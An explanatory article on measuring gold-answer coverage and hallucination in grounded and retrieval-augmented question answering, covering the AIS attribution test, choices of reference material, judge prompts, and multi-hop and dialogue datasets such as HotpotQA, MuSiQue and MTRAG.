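# Measuring Gold-Answer Coverage and Hallucination in Grounded Question Answering

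## What is checked: the answer, the gold answer and the grounding

In grounded question answering, a language model receives a question together with source material, such as a few documents, a set of passages or some rows of a table, and writes a prose answer based on that material. Two yes-or-no checks can help assess the answer. The first is whether it contains the reference answer that the dataset stores for the question, and the second is whether it contains anything that the supplied material does not support.

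In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds passages that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model uses them to answer. Developers use RAG to give a model private, specialized or recent information that was not in its training data.

The search step can fail independently of the answering step. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Teaching Nemotron Greek*, adapted a family of Nvidia models to Modern Greek and measured how often the answer was among the ten passages the search returned. It was there for 62.4% of queries with the off-the-shelf search models and for 95.5% with the adapted ones. A model cannot ground its answer in a passage it never received, so a bad search looks like bad answering unless the evaluator measures the two separately. Many evaluations therefore skip the search and give the model material known to contain the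 answer, usually mixed with material that does not.

### One question and two rows

The following case adapts an example that Zhang, Pan and colleagues gave in *The Knowledge Alignment Problem* (2023). A user asks, "Which sport has an event called America Open?" The model receives the question and two table rows:

| City | Event | Year | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | U.S. Open | 2023 | Tennis |
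| Los Angeles | U.S. Open | 2023 | Golf |

The user means the Los Angeles tournament, so the dataset stores "Golf" as the *gold answer*, the usual name for the reference answer. The two rows together are the *grounding*, the material the model has to answer from. The Los Angeles row is the *gold grounding* because it contains the correct answer. The New York row, which resembles the gold grounding but does not answer the question as the user meant it, is *irrelevant grounding*. The label "irrelevant" is slightly misleading, since nothing in the question's wording rules out New York.

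The question is vague in two ways. No event in the table is called "America Open", so the model has to match this name to the U.S. Open. The table also has two events called the U.S. Open, and the user didn't specify the city. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that fills in New York from its own training and gives a wrong answer. Their system, MixAlign, instead generates a clarifying question for the user.

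The reading benchmark that Kirouane and Petrocheilos built from Greek Wikipedia supplies 8 to 40 passages per question, about 21 on average. They chose the irrelevant passages by running a search and keeping the highest-scoring results that did not contain the answer, so these passages are much harder to dismiss than random text.

### Two yes-or-no metrics

*Coverage* is 1 if the model's answer contains everything in the gold answer, and 0 otherwise. *Hallucination* is 1 if the answer contains anything the chosen reference material does not support, and 0 otherwise. The score for a whole dataset on each metric is the share of answers marked 1, so a good system has high coverage and low hallucination.

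The two definitions come from the MixAlign paper, which Zhang and colleagues first posted in May 2023 and published in revised form in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in August 2024. They needed to show both that the system found the intended answer more often when it asked the user for clarification and that it invented less. They took the idea of support from earlier research on *attribution*, in which a statement is attributable to a source if one can truly say "according to this source, the statement holds". The models in their experiments are now retired, but the definitions do not depend on any particular model.

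### Why one score is not enough

An answer can be correct but include statements the supplied text doesn't support, or it can stay faithful to that text and still be wrong. Both happen often enough to matter, and the Greek experiments contain a clear case of each.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos scored their model's answers for correctness, by comparison with a reference answer, and for faithfulness, by comparison with the supplied passages. Before adaptation, the model was correct 29.4% of the time and faithful 25.2% of the time, so some correct answers had no support in the passages. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute this to the model reciting facts from its earlier training. After adaptation, the model was correct 66.9% of the time and faithful 84.5% of the time, so at least 17 answers in every 100 stuck to the passages and were still wrong. As the number of passages rose from 8 to 40, the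 adapted model's correctness fell from 76.5% to 59.3%, mostly because it got worse at finding the right passage, while its faithfulness fell only from 86.1% to 79.4%.

Models also often reach the right answer through unsupported steps when they reason step by step. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that labels each step of a model's reasoning over a supplied text, 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer. Sometimes the model had corrected its error. In other cases it had used memorized knowledge instead of the text, and that knowledge happened to agree with the gold answer, so the response would be scored as fully correct if only the final answer were checked.

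Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, use a pair of verdicts close to the one defined above, for questions about images. Their Coverage verdict records whether a response includes the essential facts that human annotators listed. Their No-Contradiction verdict records whether it avoids contradicting those annotators' facts, common knowledge or the image. One response about a painted mural included all four essential facts and then described the artist's signature as white, when it was black. It passed on coverage and failed on contradiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model of 2025, covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its responses but passed both checks in only 46.9%, so about a fifth of all its responses had the facts and a contradiction as well. OpenAI's GPT-5 covered less (59.9%) and contradicted less, and it passed both checks in 44.1%. Ranking the two models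 by either verdict alone gives opposite orders. (No-Contradiction is a weaker demand than the hallucination metric, because a statement can lack support without contradicting anything.)

A model can also easily pass a check of support alone without answering the question. In another part of the same benchmark, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and gets the reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports this reply, but the reply doesn't explain why revenue fell. To prevent this, they use a judge, a language model prompted to score another model's answer, to disqualify replies that do not address the request.

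A check that measures only how well the reply fits the question has the opposite flaw, because it can favor an invented answer over an *abstention*, a reply in which the model declines to answer or says it cannot tell. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a report on answering scientific questions from retrieved papers, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the highest score for relevancy, 0.756, but only 0.417 for faithfulness to the sources it cited. A more cautious system in the same study tended to abstain when the retrieved text lacked the answer, and metrics based on relevancy or word overlap penalized those abstentions. The test had only 47 queries, so the exact scores deserve little weight, but the problem is general because a fluent invented answer resembles a good answer more closely than an honest refusal does.

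The same split appears in a widely used product, Google's AI Overviews, which are generated answers shown above ordinary search results. The start-up Oumi checked 4,326 searches on behalf of the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of the answers were correct with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not support rose from 37% to 56%. So although accuracy improved, the share of all answers that were both correct and verifiable fell from about 54% to about 40%. Google disputes the study, saying it has "serious holes".

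Grounding results also depend on whether an analysis counts answers or claims. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) reports that Oumi called an answer "ungrounded" when the linked websites did not completely support it. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, describes a different analysis that counted individual claims and found that about one in nine lacked support in its cited source. The two findings may be closer than they look. If each claim independently had a one-in-nine chance of lacking support, an answer with six claims would have about an even chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. The hallucination metric scores whole answers, so a single unsupported claim changes an answer's score from 0 to 1.

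### True in the world, or supported by the material

Whether an answer is supported depends on what is in a particular text, not on whether the answer is true. Suppose a clerk had mistyped the Los Angeles row and entered "Polo" under Sport. "Polo" would then be supported but false, and the true answer, "Golf", would be unsupported. Checking support requires reading the row, and knowledge of sport would not help.

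*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) turns this distinction into a labeling procedure. One annotator compares each sentence of an answer with the supporting documents and marks it faithful or unfaithful. A second annotator then decides whether the sentence is factually correct, using the first label but not relying on it alone. All four combinations occur. For example, a sentence can be faithful but incorrect because its source is wrong or out of date. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) draws the same distinction but also counts answers that misinterpret their sources as "grounded but incorrect". This is hard to reconcile with the definition of support used here, because a row that the model misreads does not support what the model wrote.

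The meaning of "grounded" also varies across fields. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, notes that computer scientists call an answer grounded when it adheres to the documents provided, even if those documents are irrelevant or inaccurate. That standard is not enough for lawyers, so the study calls an answer "misgrounded" if it relies on a case from the wrong jurisdiction, even when it represents that case accurately.

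The meaning of "hallucination" has drifted similarly. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarization it covered any unsupported passage, even a factually correct one, and it is now used loosely for anything false. In the paper's example, a model is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone working on general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that an evaluation has to name its reference, meaning what it treats as true and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Their definition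 counts only claims that are false by that reference and leaves out claims of unknown status. The hallucination metric is stricter because it also counts claims that the material neither supports nor contradicts.

These distinctions appear in the wording of prompts. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) explicitly instructs its judge to reject a statement if it adds any detail that is absent from the document, "even a plausible one", and not to use outside knowledge. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a more ambiguous hallucination prompt, in which they asked about "untruthful or misleading facts that are not supported" by the question, the context and the gold answer. A judge could pass a true but unsupported addition because it is neither untruthful nor misleading, or flag it because it is not supported.

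Coverage measures whether an answer agrees with the gold answer, which stands in for the truth about what the user wanted to know. It does not directly measure whether the answer is true or supported by the grounding. If a dataset's gold answer is wrong or outdated, coverage measures agreement with that mistake.

### Seven answers and the steps of an evaluation

A model could plausibly give any of these answers to the question about the America Open:

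- **A:** "Golf"
- **B:** "Tennis"
- **C:** "Golf, held in New York"
- **D:** "I cannot tell which event you mean"
- **E:** "Tennis or golf"
- **F:** "Not golf; it is tennis"
- **G:** "Golf, first held in 1895"

Five of the seven contain the word "golf", but they do not all deserve the same treatment. To score them consistently, the evaluator has to make some decisions before looking at any answers.

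1. Decide what counts as support, and in which text: both rows, the Los Angeles row alone, or the rows plus anything the user has said. A later change of mind means scoring every answer again.
2. Choose a dataset that stores gold answers and identifies the gold grounding. Multi-hop questions, whose answers need facts from two or more places, and dialogues are the usual choices.
3. Make the questions as vague as those of real users, and set up a user simulator, a language model that plays the person who asked and answers the system's clarifying questions.
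4. Score coverage by comparing each answer with the gold answer, using a text-matching rule, a judge or both.
5. Score hallucination by comparing each answer with the reference material from step 1.
6. If the answers contain citations, check whether each cited source supports the statement that cites it.
7. Test the judge on a sample of answers that people have labeled, since its errors pass straight into both rates.
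8. Report coverage and hallucination side by side for the same set of answers, and say how many of those answers were abstentions.

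## Decide what counts as support

The hallucination metric takes its definition of support from *Attributable to Identified Sources* (AIS), a framework that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google introduced in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). Researchers studying dialogue, summaries and table descriptions had previously used different wording to ask whether a source supports a text, so their results were hard to compare. AIS provides one test for all three kinds of text and a procedure for applying it.

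### The test "According to P, s"

In this test, a statement *s* is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm, "with a chosen level of confidence", the sentence "According to P, *s*". The evaluator sets the level of confidence, so the test can be stricter or looser.

The test works only if *s* is a *standalone proposition*, meaning a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret with no context except the date. Rashkin and colleagues use examples about George Harrison. "He was 25 years old" is not a standalone proposition, because the reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails, because the reader can't tell when he was 25. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" passes, because the reader knows the date.

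Replies in a conversation are rarely this complete, so AIS tests a reply's *explicature*, a restatement that keeps the reply's meaning but makes sense without the conversation. Suppose a user asks how old Harrison was when the album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The explicature is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the release date as November 1968 supports this, even though it never mentions his age. The reply "the band was The Beatles" has no clear meaning in this conversation, so it has no explicature and cannot be attributable. The definition doesn't cover a question such as "Have you heard that album?" because it doesn't assert anything.

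One-word answers need the same treatment. No table row can support the bare word "Golf". Combined with the question, it becomes the statement that the sport with an event called America Open is golf. If the user has already said that the event took place in Los Angeles, the statement becomes that the America Open in Los Angeles is a golf event. An evaluator who only checks whether the word "golf" occurs in the table would also accept "tennis", which occurs there too.

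### Two questions for the annotator

Rashkin and colleagues split annotation into two stages. In the first, the annotator sees the reply and the conversation before it, but not the source, and decides whether the whole reply is interpretable. They hid the source because annotators who could see it tended to forgive unclear replies. In the second stage, the annotator sees the source and decides whether it supports everything in the reply, so a single unsupported detail means a "no". In one training example, the reply fails because it puts the opening of the New York subway in "late 1904", while the document gives only 1904.

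Annotators judged each output as a whole, partly because a source can support two parts of a text separately without supporting the combined claim. Answer C to the America Open question, "Golf, held in New York", has this problem because its two halves appear in different rows of the table.

Nine trained annotators applied the procedure to four datasets, with about 200 outputs from each model. Five of them judged each output, and the majority decided. The table shows how well they agreed about attribution, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance: 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The last column gives the share of the datasets' own reference texts that passed, counting only those the annotators could interpret.

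| Task and dataset | Source shown | Pairs of ratings that agree | Krippendorff's alpha | Reference texts attributable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational questions (QReCC) | Passage containing the answer | 89% | 0.76 | 87.8% |
| Open conversation (Wizard of Wikipedia) | One Wikipedia sentence | 88% | 0.79 | 15.6% |
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | Full article | 89% | 0.69 | 54.1% |
| Table descriptions (ToTTo) | Table and its titles | 92% | 0.74 | 91.0% |

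This is good agreement for a task that requires close reading. The ratings also passed a sanity check on QReCC, where Rashkin and colleagues compared models that received the passage with models that saw only the conversation. Among interpretable replies, about 87% to 88% were attributable with the passage and only 22% to 25% without it.

Two of the paper's authors acted as experts and rated 50 QReCC examples. Their agreement with the annotators was lower, with an alpha of 0.54. The experts were usually stricter, often about names. In one example, the passage mostly said just "mayer", and only the annotators accepted a reply that described a charity founded by John Mayer. Trained annotators may therefore slightly overstate how often replies are supported.

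The last column has a direct consequence for anyone who combines this test with coverage. About 12% of the interpretable QReCC reference answers were not attributable to the passage that came with them. One said that "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 musical *Carousel*, but the passage didn't give the year. A model that reproduced this gold answer word for word would score 1 on coverage and 1 on hallucination. (The very low figure for Wizard of Wikipedia has a simpler explanation: the people who wrote those conversations were free to add their own opinions and experiences.)

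### When the question counts as a source

For the 2023 metrics, Zhang and colleagues changed the test to "According to Question and Grounding, Answer". In AIS, the conversation helps the annotator understand a reply, but only the source can support it. The new wording lets the question support the answer as well.

There is a good reason to count the question as support. The answer "The America Open is a golf event" uses a name that appears in neither table row, but it would be harsh to call it a hallucination for repeating the user's own words. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 1,173 examples and found a mismatch between question and table in about 80% of them. In 57% of those mismatches, the user had stated a condition that the table did not cover, such as a writer's nationality when the table had no nationality column. An answer that repeats such a condition is supported only if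 the question counts as support.

But questions can also contain false statements. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gave sixteen configurations of open-weight models a "brief" of computed facts about a neighborhood, followed by a question with a false premise. The brief for a Chicago neighborhood listed no supermarket, but the question praised its supermarkets. Llama-3.1-8B correctly reported that the brief listed none, and then accepted the user's claim in eight of ten runs. If the question is treated as a full source, these answers count as supported.

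The sensible rule is to use the question to establish what the user means, including names and conditions, but not to support facts that the grounding should supply. Under this rule, an answer can include "America Open" but not the imaginary supermarkets.

The gold answer can also count as a source, as in the MixAlign hallucination prompt. This prevents the *Carousel* problem, because a model no longer loses a point for repeating it. However, a detail that appears in the gold answer but not in the grounding can then count as supported.

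In the MixAlign papers, "attribution" can also mean *attribute*, which is unrelated to whether a source supports a statement. Zhang and colleagues write that their user simulator has access to "attributions about the gold answer subject", by which they mean the column names and values of a table row, such as "City: Los Angeles" and "Year: 2023".

### Three choices of reference material

The evaluator still has to decide which grounding to use for P. This choice changes the verdicts on some answers from the first section. The verdicts in this table are for a conversation in which the user has not yet named a city, and 1 means hallucination.

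| Answer | Los Angeles row only | Both rows | Both rows plus outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Golf" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: "Tennis" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: "Golf, held in New York" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G: "Golf, first held in 1895" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The narrowest choice is to count only the gold grounding as support. Rashkin and colleagues did this for their conversational datasets, where annotators saw only the passage or sentence that went with the correct answer. The 2023 MixAlign metric similarly compared the answer with the question and the gold row's values. This choice catches a model that answers from the wrong row, as in B, but it also penalizes "Golf; the New York event of the same name is tennis", even though that answer is helpful and entirely faithful to the table.

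It also makes the two metrics overlap, because an answer taken from the wrong row usually fails both. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adding irrelevant rows lowered coverage by 25.7% to 39.4% and raised hallucination by 28.1% to 39.8%. These ranges may be similar partly because both metrics count the same mistakes.

A second option is to accept support from everything the model received. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for long documents. It counts a response as accurate only if each claim is supported by the prompt, including the user's request, or needs no support. The model may not use outside knowledge, even when that knowledge conflicts with the document. Cheng and colleagues kept the same tasks in the benchmark's second version and changed only the judges. The human annotators for *ragR* (2026), a software package for building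 and assessing RAG systems, similarly judged support from the supplied context alone and could not search the web or use their own knowledge of the subject.

This option measures the model against the text it had, and it doesn't require a dataset that marks the gold grounding. B passes but still scores 0 on coverage, so the two scores together correctly show a wrong answer with nothing invented. This option is usually the better default for an evaluation that reports both metrics.

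The loosest option also accepts outside knowledge. It counts an answer such as "Golf, held in California" as supported, because the answer adds only that Los Angeles is in California. It is hard to decide where common knowledge ends. Few people know offhand that the golf tournament began in 1895, but a language model used as the judge probably learned it in training and may accept the date. If the judge accepts every true addition, the metric no longer measures support.

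Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formalize this difference in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Let R be the reference text and *c* a claim in the answer. A *faithfulness* label is 1 if the answer contains at least one claim that R does not support (R ⊭ *c*). A *factual correctness* label is 1 only if R contradicts a claim (R ⊨ ¬*c*) or if a specific claim, such as a date or a name, is false. The two labels differ for G, which answers correctly and adds a true detail that is absent from the reference.

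Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness and compared those labels with automatic ones. For most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement with people improved when the judge's prompt asked about factual correctness instead of faithfulness. Their references were short gold answers, so almost any elaboration lacked support. The gap between faithfulness and factual correctness should be smaller when the reference is a full passage. They also say that faithfulness is often the right target for RAG, so their result is a reason not to use one label when the evaluation is about the other.

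Perez avoids the choice by recording both whether each claim comes from the brief or from outside and whether it is correct. Perez labels correct outside knowledge "recall" and does not count it as an error. This fits the experiment's instructions, which allowed the models to use general knowledge where the brief lacked information. Jacovi and colleagues told their models to use only the document, and they scored accordingly. In both cases the scoring rule matches the models' instructions, and an evaluator who changes one should change the other.

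### Earlier turns in a dialogue

When the system can ask the user questions, the conversation may contain information that the answer needs. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (Ali, Zoabi and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about models that describe images, but it also tests a language model on FaithDial, a set of conversations based on knowledge passages. The judge in that test accepts a claim if either the passage or the earlier dialogue supports it, and counts new facts from the model's own knowledge as hallucinations.

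Rashkin and colleagues' annotators reached the opposite verdict on a similar case. A user asked which other album the Verve had released, and the model repeated part of an earlier reply about *A Northern Soul*. The passage did not support the sentence, and all five annotators rejected it. Under Ali and colleagues' rule, the sentence would pass because it had already appeared in the conversation.

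If a system asks clarifying questions, at least some of the dialogue has to count as support. When the system asks for the city and the user answers "L.A.", only that reply rules out the New York row. The reply also makes B a hallucination, even when both rows count as sources, because "Tennis" now means that the event in Los Angeles is a tennis event, which the table contradicts.

Counting the system's own earlier turns as support is riskier, because a fact the model invents in its first reply would then count as support for the second. The evaluator can avoid this by accepting the system's earlier statements only where the grounding supports them. The user's clarifications can be accepted as evidence of what the user means.

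Ali and colleagues' judge also labels broken or repetitive text as hallucination. AIS removes unintelligible replies in its first stage so that they don't inflate the count of unsupported claims.

### Inference, arithmetic and background knowledge

Judge prompts differ over how far an answer may go beyond the wording of its source. A prompt in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) accepts only facts that the context "directly" supports and rules out assumptions. The grounding prompt in *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of test conversations for judges, also accepts reasonable inferences and conclusions that combine several statements, but it rejects extrapolation.

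The strict prompt works poorly for multi-hop questions if the judge takes "directly" to mean "in one sentence". The correct answer to such a question combines facts from different places, so the judge could mark every correct answer as a hallucination. A workable rule is to accept a conclusion if it follows from the facts in the material alone. If the reference is the gold grounding, it has to include the passages for every hop, not just the one where the final answer appears.

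The same rule applies to arithmetic, but the assumptions behind a calculation are often harder to check than the numbers. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, the three *Lord of the Rings* films run for 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement to be checked is that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but to accept the statement, the annotator must know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the theatrical editions, which the source specifies only for the first.

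Some evaluators have tried to keep arithmetic out of their tests. Jacovi and colleagues removed requests that needed mathematics or complex reasoning. Perez calculated every figure in advance so that the models only had to interpret the results. Perez also accepted claims that followed from the figures, such as "roughly 27,000" people per square kilometer when the figure was 26,776. An evaluator who includes arithmetic should decide beforehand how much rounding to allow.

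Annotators can need background knowledge to judge even a simple source. One model in Rashkin and colleagues' study described the baseball player Manny Trillo as having 1,562 stolen bases. The number was in the source table, but under the heading "H", so an annotator would have to know that "H" stands for hits to catch the mistake. It therefore makes sense to allow knowledge that helps someone read the source, such as abbreviations and ordinary word meanings, but not new facts about its subject.

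It is not always clear whether a claim is an inference from the supplied material or outside knowledge. Perez compared a human annotator's labels with a language model's on 2,203 claims and found 330 disagreements. The largest group, 88 claims, consisted of general remarks such as "convenience stores offer limited fresh produce", which the human labeled as inferences from the brief and the model labeled as outside knowledge. Perez's scheme accepts both labels, so these disagreements did little harm. Under a rule that allows only the supplied material, the choice of label would decide whether each of these claims counts as a hallucination.

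Claims about what is absent need a separate decision. A passage about a neighborhood that doesn't mention a supermarket is weak evidence that there is none. But Perez's brief counted all the mapped shops in the area, so "no supermarket" was a fair reading of it. The *RankJudge* prompt leaves out negative claims unless the context contradicts them. That rule is reasonable for ordinary prose but too lenient for a table presented as complete.

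### Sources that conflict or are wrong

Rashkin and colleagues told AIS annotators not to consider whether a source document was correct or trustworthy, and left that question to a separate evaluation. The clerk's mistyped "Polo" is therefore attributable. Perez likewise follows the brief when it conflicts with outside knowledge.

This rule doesn't help when two supplied sources contradict each other. Suppose a third row lists the same 2023 event in Los Angeles as polo. One row then supports "golf" and another contradicts it. A judge that searches for any supporting row will accept the answer, but a judge that reads all the rows together may not.

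In the *eTracer* (2026) benchmark, human annotators mark each piece of evidence as supporting a sentence, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The four earlier benchmarks in its comparison record only whether a sentence has support. An evaluator can use the three labels to find answers that have both supporting and contradicting evidence, and apply one rule to all of them. A cautious rule would accept "One row lists golf and another lists polo", which reports both sources accurately, and count "Golf" alone as unsupported unless the user or the dataset specifies which row to trust.

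## Choose a multi-hop or dialogue dataset

Most evaluators take their questions from an existing dataset, because writing questions, answering them and marking the evidence by hand is slow and expensive. To work with both metrics, the dataset needs short gold answers, marked gold grounding and plausible irrelevant grounding. Short gold answers make coverage easier to judge, because people will rarely disagree about whether an answer contains "Golf" but may well disagree about whether it contains everything in a 100-word reference reply. If the gold grounding is marked, the evaluator can score answers against it, or remove it to see whether the model abstains. The irrelevant grounding has to resemble the gold grounding, since otherwise the model can ignore it without understanding the question.

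Multi-hop questions and dialogues make the right grounding harder to find. The best-known datasets date from 2018 to 2022, and researchers still use them. *KGCaRe* (2026) tests question-answering systems on 500 questions from HotpotQA, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses all 2,417 answerable questions in the development set of MuSiQue. (A development set is the part of a dataset that researchers use to test a system while they build it, and its answers are usually public.)

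### HotpotQA

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected 112,779 questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. They looked for articles whose opening paragraph links to another article and showed both opening paragraphs to a crowd worker. The worker wrote a question that required both paragraphs, answered it and marked the sentences that determine the answer.

One question asks for the former band of a Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album *Apple* came out. The paragraph about Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood. A second paragraph, about the album *Return to Olympus*, names Wood as the singer of Malfunkshun, the gold answer.

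Other questions compare two things from the same list, such as two rock bands. Yang and colleagues wanted questions like "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" They avoided asking which of the two is from the UK, because the paragraph about Iron Maiden alone answers that.

In the version of HotpotQA that suits this evaluation, each question comes with two gold paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones, in random order. Yang and colleagues found the irrelevant paragraphs by searching Wikipedia for text that shares words with the question. The evidence labels are unusually detailed, marking individual sentences. For the hallucination metric, however, using both gold paragraphs in full as the gold grounding is safer, because otherwise an answer that mentions a detail from an unmarked sentence would count as a hallucination.

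The test answers are not public. *F1 is Not Enough!* (2020) explains that researchers submit a model to a leaderboard and receive its scores. Checking each answer against its grounding therefore requires the development set, which has 7,405 questions.

### MuSiQue

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) works in the opposite direction, joining single-hop questions from five existing datasets into multi-hop ones. Two questions can be joined if the answer to the first is a named entity that appears in the second.

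The question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" combines three simpler ones. Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Crowd workers saw the chain of simple questions and wrote one question that covered them all.

Before this step, Trivedi and colleagues filtered out links that a model could skip. They hid the earlier answer in each later question, so a question about the currency of Northern Ireland became one about the currency of an unnamed place. They discarded the question if trained models could still find the answer in the passages. This left only 26.5% of the later questions. They also removed first questions that models could answer without a passage, which left 74.5% of the first questions.

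The result is 24,814 questions with two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs. The dataset includes the simple questions, their answers and the supporting paragraph for each hop. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) points out, in a comparison with HotpotQA, that it doesn't mark individual sentences.

Each question also has an unanswerable counterpart with the same wording. To make it, Trivedi and colleagues picked one of the simple questions at random and built a new set of paragraphs in which its answer never appears. For the Giles question, they might leave out every paragraph that mentions Belfast. This is more thorough than removing only the marked paragraph, because another paragraph could contain the same fact. One author checked 50 items by hand and agreed with the answerability label for 45.

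### OTT-QA and HybriDialogue

*Open Question Answering over Tables and Text* (Chen, Chang et al., 2020) introduced OTT-QA, a set of about 45,000 questions that mostly require both a table and a text passage. One question is how many points per game LeBron James averaged in the NBA season that Covid suspended. A passage identifies the season, and a table of James's career statistics has a row for it. *BlendSQL* (2024), a query language for tables and text, handles this question by searching for passages about the NBA and Covid, then accepting only a season that appears in the table's "Year" column.

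Most of the questions come from HybridQA, an earlier dataset whose question writers had the table in front of them, so some wrote "the players" when they meant the Netherlands players listed in the table. Chen and colleagues asked workers to add the fewest words needed to give each question a single answer without the table. They then sent back the most awkward quarter for rewording. They also collected 2,200 new questions about tables that HybridQA had not used.

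OTT-QA has two drawbacks for this kind of evaluation. Chen and colleagues designed it for systems that search more than 400,000 tables and 5 million passages, so the evaluator has to assemble a small set of tables and passages to ground each question. The dataset also doesn't record exactly where the answer is. Chen and colleagues estimated the location by searching for the answer's text in the table and its linked passages, and a manual check found errors in about 15% of cases.

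*HybriDialogue* (Nakamura, Levy and colleagues, 2022) turned OTT-QA questions into conversations. A crowd worker received a complex question and played both a "seeker" who asks simpler questions and an "expert" who answers them. Nakamura and colleagues gave both roles to one worker because two people might drift from the original question. The conversation had to reach an answer in four to six turns, and for each turn the worker selected a paragraph, a whole table, one or more rows, or a single cell as evidence. In the paper's examples, "Do you have a list of Steve's accomplishments?" needs the whole table, while a follow-up about whether he competed in Grand Prix events needs particular rows.

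The dataset has 4,844 conversations and 21,070 turns. Its evidence marks suit an evaluation that supplies table rows, but the conversations are series of easy questions rather than a vague question followed by a clarification. To test clarifying questions, an evaluator would still have to make the questions vague and simulate the user.

Copying the gold answers from OTT-QA is also risky. Nakamura and colleagues automatically approved a conversation if OTT-QA's answer appeared in it. They reviewed the rest by hand and kept some good conversations in which the worker had made up a different final question, so the answer in the conversation is the safer reference. The test set has only 243 conversations. If the evaluator scores just the last turn of each, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

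### Conversations with free-form replies

In Wizard of Wikipedia, one person plays an apprentice who wants to learn about a topic and another plays a better-informed wizard. The dataset has 22,300 dialogues, according to Nakamura and colleagues. The AIS results showed that few of the wizard's replies are fully attributable to the Wikipedia sentence paired with them. For FaithDial (2022), annotators edited the unsupported replies to make them faithful to the source.

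FaithDial works well for the hallucination metric but poorly for coverage. If an apprentice says "Tell me about golf", many replies are acceptable, and a model shouldn't lose a point for choosing a different fact from the one in the gold reply. The same applies to OpenDialKG, a set of conversations whose evidence is paths through a graph of facts. *RHO (ρ)* (Ji, Liu et al., 2022) gives an example in which a reply says that Patrick Stewart directed *X-Men 2* in 2004. The graph names Bryan Singer as the director and gives no date, so the reply contradicts the graph about the director and adds an unsupported date.

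More recent benchmarks resemble the way people use RAG products. For *MTRAG*, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) had annotators hold conversations with a working RAG system. After each question, the annotator corrected the set of retrieved passages and then the reply. The benchmark has 110 conversations averaging 7.7 turns. Each of its 842 tasks consists of one user question and the conversation before it. Some questions make no sense without that conversation. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks who runs Apple and then types "its address?"

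Annotators edited the system's reply in 92% of MTRAG's turns, so the reference replies reflect a lot of human work. These replies average 97 words when the passages contain at least a partial answer. Almost no independently written answer will contain everything in a reply that long, so nearly all answers would score 0 on coverage. To measure coverage with MTRAG, an evaluator should first reduce each reference reply to a list of essential facts, as Cheng and colleagues did for images.

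*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) followed this with 666 tasks, each from a different conversation. It added banking and telecommunications to the original four subject areas and included more of the questions that had caused trouble. Unanswerable and partially answerable questions make up 28% of the tasks, compared with 15% in MTRAG. It also includes underspecified questions, for which the right reply is to ask what the user meant or list the options. Most of the models tested answered one plausible interpretation instead. This makes MTRAG-UN the closest of these benchmarks to the America Open problem, although it doesn't include the user's reply to the clarifying question.

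### Questions that need only one passage

A question can appear to need two passages even though a model can guess the answer from one. Trivedi and colleagues describe a HotpotQA question about a famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The model is meant to identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut and then find his novel. But only one person in the supplied paragraphs is known for a satirical novel, so the model can skip the first step.

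To find out how common such shortcuts are, Trivedi and colleagues trained models with part of the input missing. One model selected a single paragraph and answered from it alone. Another was given all the paragraphs but not the question, and a third was given only the question. The table gives their F1 scores, which measure an answer's word overlap with the gold answer on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, "Barack Obama" scores 80 against "President Barack Obama". The last row shows how well people did with the question and all the paragraphs.

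| Input | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| All paragraphs, no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Question, no paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| People with everything | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

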